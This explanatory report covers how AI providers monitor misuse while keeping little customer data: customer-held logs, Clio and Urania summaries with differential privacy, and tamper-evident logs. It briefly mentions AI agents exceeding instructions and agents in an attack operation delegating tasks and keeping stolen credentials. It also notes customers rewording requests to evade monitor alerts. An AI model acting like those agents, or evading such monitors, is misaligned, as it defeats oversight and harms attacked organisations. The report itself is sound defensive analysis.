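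Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers the design feasible and sees verification as the hard part, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, also lists software updates, trust boundaries, appeals and incidents among the challenges of such systems. Sealed processors could let outsiders check which software ran. In early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the criteria its software uses to classify activity as a cyberattack.

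Moving the store to the customer also changes the size and frequency of leaks. One break-in could expose 300 million requests if the hypothetical provider keeps everything, but about 3,000 if each customer keeps its own. Suppose every store has a 1% chance of leaking each year. The expected loss is three million requests a year in both cases, but central storage would leak all 300 million about once a century, while customer-held storage would produce about 1,000 small leaks every year.

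A large bank may protect its stored conversations better than the provider would, but a small clinic probably would not. Some customers would also start storing conversations they used to delete. As Convective puts it, the retention has moved into "a bucket you own", and the customer's policies have to cover it.

### When customers investigate themselves

Anthropic argues that customers should run their own investigations, partly for confidentiality. Flags still benefit from human review, but many customers must follow rules about who may see legal advice, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports. Their own employees already have the training and permission to handle this material. Large companies also have long experience monitoring staff for misconduct, and Anthropic says they wanted help extending this to AI agents.

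How well this works depends on who is misusing the model:

| Source of the misuse | What the customer wants | What the alert is likely to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with a stolen key | To end the misuse and the extra bills | The customer replaces the key |
| An AI agent that exceeds its instructions | To stop it before it does damage | The customer shuts it down, if someone reads the alert in time |
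| An employee acting alone | Usually to stop it, perhaps quietly | The customer intervenes, unless that employee handles the alerts |
| A client of a reseller | To end the risk without losing the client | The reseller may accept a weak explanation |
| The customer itself | To continue undetected | The customer learns that the monitor has noticed |

In the last case, the alert can help the attacker. A company developing malware could reword its requests until the alerts stop, much as best-of-N attackers do. The provider could avoid this by delaying the alert or including less detail when it suspects the customer, but an innocent customer whose key had been stolen would then learn of the theft later. Neither company's announcement describes such an exception.

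A customer could also delete the evidence. OpenAI's index should show that a record is missing, but not what it contained. Someone other than the customer would still have to decide whether the loss was an accident.

Admitting only vetted customers reduces this conflict of interest, since a large hospital has little reason to attack other companies' networks. Limiting the transitional ZDR offer mainly to internal business applications also excludes many cases in which a customer would have to judge its own paying clients. But vetting does little to protect against a rogue administrator, and it gets harder if a provider extends the arrangement to thousands of small companies.

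### Suspending an account on a label

OpenAI can use the category and severity of an alert to decide whether to suspend a customer. It also has the account's metadata, but it cannot check the alert against what was written unless the customer shares the text. Refusing to share may look suspicious, but an innocent law firm may have to refuse because its clients have not consented.

The invented provider's daily count would flag 22 accounts, eight of which are being misused. Suppose the owners of six misused accounts discover that their keys were stolen and report it, while ten of the 14 innocent customers share their conversations and clear their names. Six accounts remain silent, and two of those are being misused. The share being misused is 33% among the silent accounts, compared with 36% among all the flagged accounts before the provider asked anyone, so in this example silence gives the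 provider no additional evidence of guilt.

If OpenAI withdraws a customer's zero data retention (ZDR) for a model because of severe risks, it can fall back on Safety Retention, which lets it keep any of the customer's content that its classifiers flag on that model and have people read it. This gives reviewers evidence from future requests but not earlier ones, and the advance written notice gives a guilty customer time to stop or move elsewhere.

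Anthropic can likewise withdraw transitional ZDR after misuse. It says the permanent system requires no review by its employees, and Pogorelec reports that they cannot review the content. An industry group quoted in Anthropic's announcement says eight of its members helped define when a person may look at the content. The announcement does not state those conditions, so it is unclear what would happen if a customer refused to investigate a serious alert.

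### Patterns across several customers

An attacker with stolen keys from ten companies can send a few requests through each. Each company then stores a small part of the attack, under its own keys and access rules. To connect the parts, the monitor has to compare information from all ten companies.

Anthropic says effective detection requires connecting data across time and accounts, and OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks its system should address. Those accounts could all belong to one customer, though, and neither company explains in its announcement whether the software compares the conversations of different customers. If it does, customers have to accept that a program reads their text alongside a competitor's, even if no person does. Otherwise, the provider has to connect the accounts through labels and metadata, which has statistical limits.

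Splitting the checks among operators also makes it harder to connect related attacks. Amazon runs the checks for Bedrock customers and Google runs them for its own customers, each within its own environment. If an attacker used one stolen key at Amazon, one at Google and one at Anthropic, each company would hold only part of the evidence. They could exchange alerts, but two alerts labeled "cyber attack, high" would not show that the attacks had the same target.

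Anthropic learned more about the platform for life-science researchers because its developers also used accounts outside the ZDR service. If the developers had controlled the storage for all their conversations, Anthropic would have had to ask the people it suspected for the evidence.

### Whether the provider needs the text

Anthropic argues that a provider that analyses each exchange separately and discards it immediately cannot catch the most sophisticated misuse. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic's September threat report documents an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A check limited to one session might show an agent logging in with a valid password, but not the earlier session in which another agent stole it.

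OpenAI and many customers do not dispute this, but they deny that the provider has to hold the conversations or let its staff read them. However good the provider's intentions, a bank may need new contracts, notices to its own clients and another set of security checks if a new company stores its sensitive data. Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo, approved of Anthropic's later system because "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection". The quotation appears in the announcement, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* attributes it to him.

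Gogia thinks the disagreement is about evidence. He told CBINEWS that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains something. In August, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards moves Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position on who keeps the text. The companies still differ on how much to keep, since OpenAI stores selected exchanges while Anthropic's monitor reads a rolling window of traffic.

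Anthropic's transitional offer is in tension with its claim that storage is essential. Eligible customers have been able to use its strongest public models with no conversations stored for monitoring. Anthropic may have judged the risk acceptable because it chose the customers and set a time limit, but that suggests the need for storage depends partly on who the customer is.

The companies could test how much detection depends on stored text. Anthropic has kept conversations from many Fable customers since June, so it could take the attacks it confirmed in them and check how many a monitor would have found from scores and metadata alone. It could repeat the test with only 6% of the conversations, and again with each customer's conversations kept separate. Neither company's announcement includes a detection rate for any of these arrangements.

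## Measuring use in aggregate with differential privacy

Customer-held logs help a provider deal with particular accounts. A provider also wants to know about overall use, such as whether fraud is rising or whether people have started using a new model for something nobody foresaw. It can answer these questions with statistics about many users, without showing staff anyone's conversations. But statistics can also reveal private information. If a report mentions that one user in a small town asked about bankruptcy, the neighbours may guess who it was. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much the statistics can reveal about any one person, which also prevents anyone from using them to find a single misuser.

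### Anthropic's Clio

The first published system of this kind at a large AI company was Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic describe in a paper of the same name. It takes a sample of stored conversations and processes them in five steps:

1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user wants done, leaving out private details.
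2. Clio computes an embedding of each answer and sorts similar answers into clusters.
3. It drops clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that could identify a person or a small group.

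An analyst then browses titles such as "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (search engine optimisation, or making web pages rank higher in searches) and sees how many conversations each covers.

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it got 84% right. The researchers attribute part of the drop to overlapping categories and to Claude's tendency to avoid writing about such subjects.

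The scoring model checked for private details at each step in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. It found them in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the individual answers and none of the cluster summaries. The model had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but those examples did not include deliberate attempts to fool it.

Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. The invented provider's 10 million daily requests would cost about $4,900 if each were a separate conversation of similar length.

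Anthropic used Clio for safety in three ways, one of which was to find coordinated misuse. Clio grouped conversations in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule, but staff investigated the accounts, found a spam network and banned it. They also banned resellers and a group of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play.

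Anthropic also looked for unforeseen harms after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, and before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules prohibit.

Anthropic compared its safety classifiers with a second set of ratings from Claude, cluster by cluster. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed translations of sexual content.

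For this safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster size or the privacy scoring. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, staff can link these results to individual accounts, but only a few employees are allowed to see them.

Clio limits who sees content, but it does not reduce how much content Anthropic keeps, and Anthropic excludes zero-retention customers from it. A provider that deletes everything could run Clio's first step, which summarizes each conversation, while the text is in memory. But the provider would need summaries from many conversations at once to form clusters. Because each summary contains information from someone's conversation, storing the summaries for even a day would break a promise to keep no content.

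Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The researchers received only clusters and counts. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says the company passes clusters that show misuse to its safety team as standard practice.

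These clusters are a poor measure of how common misuse is. The instructions for naming them favour clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) recommends counting with fixed categories and using the clusters to understand what those categories contain. Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford group because it suspected that a badly phrased question had made the results misleading.

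### How much the summaries leak

Clio's protections depend on language models following instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested these protections against an attacker. They ran a local copy of Clio on 1,000 chats from the public WildChat collection and added invented medical chats, one at a time. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, could plant conversations in the data, and tried to learn the patient's disease from the finished summaries.

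With Claude models running the copy, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of patients. Guessing from the known facts alone was right for 22%. When the attacker answered only if a summary appeared to reveal the disease, it answered for 17% of patients and was right every time. With Qwen, a family of Chinese models, it answered for 65% and was right 98% of the time.

The risk to each person fell as the sample grew. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, the attacker could identify the disease of only 2% of patients in the Claude version, but the diseases it named were still always correct. Annamalai and colleagues also ran Clio's privacy scoring on 163 summaries from which they had extracted a disease. It flagged none and gave more than half the top score for privacy.

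Anthropic commissioned its own test from a group at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks trying to identify people from the clusters in the 2026 studies. The group identified nobody, but it worked only from the finished clusters and did not plant conversations. It did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and in response Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

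Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It publishes a sample's dates only after the study, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected and pass both automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors are reported to routinely put very large numbers of conversations into Claude.

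Random selection is Anthropic's best defence here. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, the patient's chat will usually not be in the data. But the experiment shows that Anthropic cannot quantify the remaining risk, because it depends on how well a model resists instructions that nobody has written yet.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy replaces that reliance on a model's behaviour with a limit that holds against any attacker. A procedure M, which includes some random noise, satisfies it if

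Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

for every possible set of results E and every pair of data sets x and x′ that differ by one record. Either data set may be the one with the extra record. In words, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result only slightly.

In differential privacy, the number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε gives more privacy. One record can make a result at most 11% more likely at ε = 0.1, at most 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and at most about 22,000 times as likely at ε = 10.

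The number δ (delta) allows for a small chance that this limit fails. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. A procedure that published each account's full record with a probability of one in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001, but at the invented provider, with its 100,000 accounts, it would expose one customer on average each time it ran.

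Engineers usually meet the definition by adding noise to a count. Adding or removing one account changes a count of accounts by at most one. If the provider adds a random whole number z, with probability proportional to e^(−ε|z|), a result becomes less likely by a factor of e^ε with each step away from the true count. Shifting the true count by one therefore changes the probability of any published number by at most a factor of e^ε, so δ can be zero.

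Further analysis of a published result cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. But each new result computed from the same records adds to the privacy loss, and in the simplest accounting the total loss is the sum of the ε values.

### Google's Urania

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system at Google that produces summaries like Clio's with this guarantee. It works as follows:

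1. A language model summarises each conversation in a sentence, and Urania computes an embedding of the sentence.
2. A clustering algorithm with added noise chooses the centres of the clusters, and Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
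5. A language model writes a title and description for the cluster from those keywords alone.

The model in the last step has no access to the conversations, so nobody can make it reveal one. The keyword list also needs protection, because a rare word could identify someone. Liu and colleagues either build the list from public data or add noise when they select words from private conversations.

The Urania paper compares Urania with Simple-Clio, a simplified version of Clio that it introduces, on a public collection of chats. The table shows how many of Simple-Clio's topics Urania also found. Each total ε is the sum of the values used for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list.

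| Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

At ε = 5, the lowest value, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even then, the privacy guarantee is fairly weak, since one conversation can make a result up to 148 times as likely.

A language model acting as judge preferred Urania's summaries to Simple-Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. But when it scored the summaries separately, both sets averaged below 1.4 out of 5. The preference may also hide uninformative labels. For example, when a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Simple-Clio filed the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", a label from which a safety analyst would learn almost nothing.

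To test privacy, Liu and colleagues ran both Urania and Simple-Clio 200 times on about 100 artificial conversations, and included one sensitive health conversation in half of the runs. They then tried to tell from the summaries whether it had been included. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against Simple-Clio. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) calls this evidence of significantly stronger protection. However, a score from 200 runs varies by about 0.04 by chance, so the 0.05 difference could easily be luck. The test also used ε = 21, which provides almost no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

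Annamalai and colleagues provide stronger evidence, although Kairouz worked on both papers. When their attacker named a disease from Urania's output at ε = 25, it was right 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50, it was right 58% to 100% of the time. They chose these high values of ε for the comparison and do not recommend them.

Urania's guarantee covers individual conversations rather than whole users. Knop and Liu describe ε as a limit on the influence of "any single user's contributions", but the paper proves this only for users with one conversation each and lists protection for whole users as an open problem. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, the guarantee weakens from ε to as much as 100ε. To protect customers, a provider should therefore treat everything from one account as a single record.

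In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, a later study at Google, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images. They report a total ε of at most 0.04 for all their aggregate statistics. At that setting, noise would typically change a single count by at least 35, which hardly matters when a category holds many thousands of conversations. They also excluded every cluster of fewer than 50 conversations, where rare misuse would be.

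Urania is much worse at answering precise questions. In *SHIP* (2026), Chen, Ni and colleagues gave an AI agent the released results and asked it factual questions about the underlying chats. The agent answered 6% correctly at ε = 1 and 7% at ε = 10 using Urania's results, compared with 63% and 59% using results from their own system, SHIP. SHIP starts from the analyst's questions, sorts conversations into categories that suit those questions, and publishes an artificial table with similar statistics. Chen and colleagues designed it for this kind of test, whereas Urania is meant for open-ended browsing.

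### Why a single misuser stays hidden

Suppose the provider's checks produce a list of accounts they consider misused, and the provider releases only differentially private statistics about the list. An analyst wants to work out from these statistics whether account 48210 is on it. Let E be all the results that would lead the analyst to answer yes. The probability of E when the account is on the list is the test's true-positive rate, and its probability when the account is not on the list is the false-positive rate. The definition then becomes

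true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ near zero and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate is at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. If the analyst tested all 100,000 accounts this way, they would on average wrongly flag about 100 innocent customers and correctly flag at most about 0.03 misused accounts out of ten.

A better algorithm cannot get round this, because the inequality applies to every possible test. It also protects guilty and innocent accounts equally. The provider could raise ε, but it would have to raise it a long way. The daily count of classifier hits caught 80% of misused accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.014%. To match that, the statistics would need an ε of at least

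ln(0.80 / 0.00014) ≈ 8.7

at which one account can make a result about 5,700 times as likely. The guarantee would then protect innocent customers very little. Anthropic resolves the same conflict by removing protections from the safety version of Clio and restricting who can see the results.

The limit is looser for groups. If k accounts join the list together, the definition applies once for each, and e^ε becomes e^(kε). The allowance for δ grows too, but stays negligible if δ is small enough. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the limits are:

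| Accounts in the group | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 7 or more | No limit |

An attacker who spreads work over many accounts may become easier to notice in the statistics, as long as the provider's checks mark each account in some way. The statistics can show that the group exists, but not which accounts belong to it. A company with seven accounts also gets less privacy protection than a company with one.

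### Counting ten misused accounts

How accurately the provider can measure the group depends on where it adds the noise. With central noise, a trusted party sees the exact data, computes the total and adds noise once. If ten accounts are on the list and ε = 1, the published count is typically off by about 1.4, and it falls between 7 and 13 about 97% of the time.

This is accurate enough for an alarm. If the true count were normally zero, the provider could investigate whenever the published count reached seven. It would detect the ten accounts about 99% of the time and raise a false alarm less than once in a thousand counts.

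With local noise, nobody has to be trusted with the true answers, because each account's answer is randomised before anyone collects it. At ε = 1, an account's software reports the truth with a probability of 73% and the opposite with a probability of 27%. Even with no misuse, about 26,900 of the 100,000 accounts would report a "yes", and chance would move that total by about 140. Ten misused accounts raise it by only five. After the provider corrects for the expected false answers, its estimate has a typical error of

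√(100,000 × 0.731 × 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269) ≈ 300

so ten misused accounts are indistinguishable from none. The provider would need roughly 600 before the count stood out clearly.

An AI provider has less need for local noise than a company that never receives its users' data, because its software already processes every prompt. The provider could still randomise each label before logging it, so that a thief or a court would get only the randomised version. Customers who hold their own logs could also randomise their answers to a survey about misuse. In both cases, the provider would have to accept the larger error that local noise causes.

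Frequent reports weaken either privacy or accuracy, even with central noise. If the provider published a count every day at ε = 1, an account that stayed on the list for 30 days would have a total ε of 30. To keep the monthly total at 1, each daily count could use only ε = 1/30, and its typical error would rise to about 42, enough to hide the ten accounts again. A single monthly count at ε = 1 is far more useful, although a new problem might go unnoticed for weeks.

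The noise added for differential privacy is often a smaller problem than the classifier's errors. The classifier flags about 22 accounts a day, of which only eight are being misused. The noise adds an error of 1.4, which hardly changes the count, and differential privacy does not correct the 14 mistaken flags.

### Where aggregate figures help

Aggregate figures work well for tracking trends. A rise from 10 misused accounts to 40 in a month would be obvious at ε = 1. The provider can compute these figures using only the labels in its content-free log, so the method works under zero data retention.

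Aggregate measurements can also reveal new kinds of misuse, but only after these have spread. The name of a category that nobody listed in advance could itself identify someone, so the system must not publish it until enough accounts share it. When Urania selects keywords from private conversations, it adds noise to the number of records that contain each keyword and publishes the keyword only if the result exceeds a threshold. If each account counts as one record and contributes one keyword, with ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, Liu and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 14. A keyword from 10 accounts then has about a 0.5% chance of being published, compared with 73% for 15 accounts and 99.8% for 20. If each account may contribute five keywords, the threshold rises to 66.

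SHIP reduces this problem by having a language model suggest plausible categories that the noisy search missed. A provider could also add "attacks on water systems" to its list before anyone attempts one. But a harm that is rare and unforeseen will still be missing from the list. Discovering new categories also requires keeping some content for a while, as Clio does. Chen and colleagues report that Google has run a similar analysis in sealed hardware, which limits who can read the content in the meantime.

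Public reporting is the most natural use of differential privacy. Every month, the provider could publish differentially private counts of the accounts it suspended for fraud, malware and each other kind of misuse. If it counts each account under only one heading, the values of ε do not add up across headings. Even a competitor who knew every other suspended customer could not tell with any confidence whether a particular law firm had been suspended.

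Differentially private statistics don't help a company find out who broke into its network at 02:12 on 3 December. A noisy count might confirm that the provider's checks flagged several cyberattacks that night, but the investigator needs an account number. A customer who appeals against a suspension likewise needs the evidence about its own account. The provider therefore has to keep account-level entries alongside its statistics, and protect those entries by restricting who can read them and how long it keeps them.

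## Protecting the log from alteration and committing to deleted content

Access rules do not protect a log from the people who run it. The entry for account 48210 records that the provider stopped the model's answer in the early hours of 3 December. If the model had given an attacker working instructions, an engineer could have changed "answer sent" to "answer stopped" before the investigators arrived, to hide the failure. The provider has deleted the text, so nobody could check the altered entry against it. Someone who broke into the provider's systems could also erase the entries recording the break-in.

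A tamper-evident log is designed to let others detect alterations to it. A related technique, the commitment, lets them check a customer's copy of a conversation against the log even though the provider kept no copy.

### Chaining entries together

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Each time the provider writes an entry, it computes a hash of that entry together with the previous hash:

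hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, entryⱼ)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any data into 32 bytes. If somebody changes entry 5, it no longer matches the stored hash h₅. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch, and will also find one if somebody has deleted an entry or swapped two.

A hash chain protects its last entry poorly because no later hash depends on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a chain of 10,000 simulated agent actions. They detected the changes at every position except the last entry.

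A competent forger would also recompute every hash from the altered entry onwards, producing a valid chain. A laptop could do this for a day's 10 million entries in seconds. The chain therefore reveals the alteration only if the forger lacks something needed to rebuild it, such as a secret key, or if somebody else already holds a copy of a later hash.

### Destroying old keys

In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, worked out how to keep the key from a later intruder. The machine that writes the log shares a secret starting key, A₀, with a trusted machine somewhere else. For each entry, the logging machine does the following:

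1. It computes the next hash in the chain.
2. It uses the current key, Aⱼ, to compute an authentication code for that hash. Nobody without the key can produce the right code.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the old key.

An intruder who takes over after entry 5,000 finds only the key for entry 5,001. Nobody can run the hash function backwards to recover the earlier keys, so the intruder can forge later entries but not earlier ones. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can recompute all the keys and check the whole log. Cryptographers call this property forward security. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) developed its theory, with audit logs as one use.

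Schneier and Kelsey's scheme also encrypts each entry with its own key, which the machine derives from Aⱼ and the type of entry. The trusted machine can give an investigator the keys to particular entries, which let the investigator read those entries but not alter them. A provider could use this to let a reviewer handling an appeal open only one account's entries. Axoflow's *The secure-logging manual page* describes a similar scheme already available for syslog-ng, a common logging program. It encrypts each entry with its own key and immediately discards the key.

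Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged their scheme's limits. Once intruders control the logging machine, they can make it write whatever they want. Cryptography also cannot stop anyone from deleting entries, but it ensures that the trusted machine will detect the deletion the next time the two machines communicate. The scheme is unnecessary if the logging machine has a fast and reliable connection to the trusted one, because it can send each entry there as it is written.

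*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an earlier system that stored its authentication codes unencrypted beside the log entries. An intruder could delete the most recent entries and put back the code from an older entry, so that the log appeared to end there. The paper's own system, Nitro, which records what programs do on a Linux computer, encrypts the codes it stores.

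Forward security gives outsiders little protection against the provider. If the provider also runs the trusted machine, it has A₀ and can recompute every key and rewrite the log from the first entry. A court that doubts the provider's honesty needs someone else to hold A₀, or the provider to have published a hash that it cannot retract.

### Merkle trees

Publishing the last hash of a chain commits the provider to every entry in it, but single entries are awkward to check. To show a customer that one entry belongs to the day's chain, the provider would have to supply a hash for every later entry. At 32 bytes per hash, that averages about 160 megabytes for a day with 10 million entries.

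A Merkle tree makes the proof much smaller. The provider hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, called the root. With four entries, the tree looks like this:

- The bottom level holds the hashes of entries 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- The middle level holds the hash of 1 and 2 together, and the hash of 3 and 4 together.
- The root is the hash of those two.

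To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the provider supplies the hash of entry 4 and the joint hash of entries 1 and 2. The customer hashes entry 3, combines it with these two values in order and compares the result with the published root. This inclusion proof needs one hash per level, and the number of levels grows slowly because each level halves the number of hashes. Ten million entries need 24 levels, since 2²³ is about 8.4 million and 2²⁴ about 16.8 million, so the proof is 24 hashes long, or 768 bytes. After a year the log would hold 3.65 billion entries, and the proof would need only 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes.

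Auditors also need to know that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) shows how to prove this with a consistency proof, which an auditor can check without seeing any entries. Suppose the log had three entries when an auditor last looked and now has seven. The provider sends five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The auditor computes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match the published roots, the first three entries have not changed.

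Crosby and Wallach tested their design on a log of 80 million events. An inclusion proof took 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. One processor core handled 1,750 events a second, or 10,500 if another machine computed the digital signatures. The invented provider averages 116 requests a second, so even 2009 hardware could have kept up. Crosby and Wallach also describe how to delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that no others have been removed, which helps a provider that has promised to delete its logs after a fixed period. The same structure would suit the log of reviewers' access to stored conversations.

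The best-known use of Merkle trees in logs is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, specifies the system in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021). A log returns a signed timestamp for a certificate, and anyone who has the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. If the log's operator cannot supply one, the timestamp is evidence against the operator.

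### Making sure everyone sees the same log

A dishonest provider could keep two trees and show the owner of account 48210 a log that contains the entry for 3 December, but show a regulator one that does not. Each log would pass every check against its own root. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried this by splitting a log at ten points. They detected none of the splits with a chain or a Merkle tree alone, but detected all ten when they also published the roots on a blockchain, a public record maintained by many independent computers.

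Readers can also catch the provider by comparing roots with each other, as IETF drafts for Certificate Transparency explain. In Crosby and Wallach's design, customers pass each root to several auditors as soon as they receive it, and at least one auditor has to be honest. Somebody has to make the comparison, because tampering goes unnoticed if nobody examines the log.

The provider can rewrite recent entries unnoticed until it publishes the next root. Publishing one root a day, at midnight, would leave it almost 22 hours to alter an entry made at 02:12, while publishing one a minute would leave it at most 60 seconds. At the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues projected, publishing a root costs about $6.89 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and about a quarter of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. One root a minute would therefore cost about $9,900 a day on Ethereum and $3.30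 on the cheaper network.

If everyone involved can agree on a third party beforehand, a provider could use a timestamping service or an existing public log, which may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. Schneier and Kelsey suggested that machines could also record each other's latest hashes in their own logs, so that a forger would have to alter several logs at once. Competing AI companies could do this without revealing any log entries.

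### Committing to a text before deleting it

These techniques protect the log entry, but the entry for account 48210 contains only a label, some lengths and other metadata. The provider can extend the protection to the deleted text by adding a commitment, a value that hides the text but lets anyone who later receives a copy check that it matches.

A plain hash of the prompt is binding, because nobody knows how to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. It does not always hide the prompt. Suppose the insurer's software sends many requests in this form:

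*Summarise the claims history of policyholder 4839201756*

Only the ten-digit number changes, so there are 10 billion possible prompts. Anyone who knows the wording and has the log can hash all of them and look for the one that matches. A high-end graphics card can compute roughly 20 billion short SHA-256 hashes a second, so the search takes about a second. A single laptop core computing ten million a second takes about 17 minutes. A longer hash would not help much, because the weakness is the small number of possible prompts. For the same reason, the provider had to use a secret key to encode network addresses.

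The remedy is to hash the text together with a secret random value, r, which is 32 bytes long:

c = H(r, text)

An attacker now has to guess r as well as the policy number. There are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible values of r, and a billion such graphics cards would need around 10⁵⁰ years to try them all. The provider stores c and erases r together with the text. If it kept r in the log, an attacker could again find the policy number in about a second.

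Each request needs its own random value. If the insurer reused one, identical prompts would get identical commitments and the log would show which questions it had repeated. Revealing r to settle a dispute about one prompt would also let others test guesses about the rest. An average account makes 3,000 requests a month, and the customer would have to keep a separate value safe for each. The customer can instead derive every value from a single master key, much as Bindschaedler and colleagues derive their encryption keys, but anyone who obtains that key can derive all the values too.

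The commitment also protects customers from each other. An inclusion proof contains the hash of a neighbouring entry, which may belong to a competitor. If that entry held only an account number, a time, a label and some coarse lengths, a customer might guess its contents and check the guess against the hash. A commitment in every entry prevents this by adding 32 unpredictable bytes, which adds a negligible 320 megabytes a day to the log. Data protection law may still treat the commitment left after the content is deleted as personal data.

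### A dispute a year later

Suppose the owner of account 48210 still insists that it was testing its own network on 3 December 2026, while the company that suffered the break-in says the model helped to attack it. With commitments, the provider and its customer would have handled the request like this:

1. The customer's software sent the prompt together with a random value r.
2. The provider computed c from r, the prompt and whatever part of the answer it had returned. It put c in the log entry, sent the customer a signed receipt containing c, and erased the text and r.
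3. The customer's software computed c for itself, confirmed that it matched, and saved the text, r and the receipt.
4. Within a minute, the provider published a root that covered the entry.

When the case reaches court in December 2027, the customer hands over the text and r. The court's expert computes c from them, finds it in the log entry and uses 24 hashes to check the entry against the root published a year earlier. If everything matches, the customer cannot have removed an incriminating sentence since the root was published, and the provider cannot claim that the customer asked for something else. The length and classifier score in the entry would not be enough to establish this.

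The provider can't start this process alone, because it has neither the text nor r. If the customer has deleted the text or lost r, the 32-byte commitment is useless. A court might order the customer to produce the records, or draw its own conclusions if they are missing, but the commitment would not help the court determine whether the loss was innocent or deliberate.

An honest customer can also fail the test by accident, because even one extra space changes the hash. A database that trims spaces or converts quotation marks would make a genuine record look forged. With structured data, two programs can write the same fields in a different order, which also changes the hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) therefore treats the rules for turning a record into bytes as part of the system's security. The customer should store exactly the bytes that it hashed.

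The provider could commit to each message separately, so a law firm could reveal one exchange and keep the others private. But a customer could then show a court the message where it claimed to own the network and leave out the next one, where it asked how to avoid detection. Recording the number of messages in the conversation would at least show the court that some were missing.

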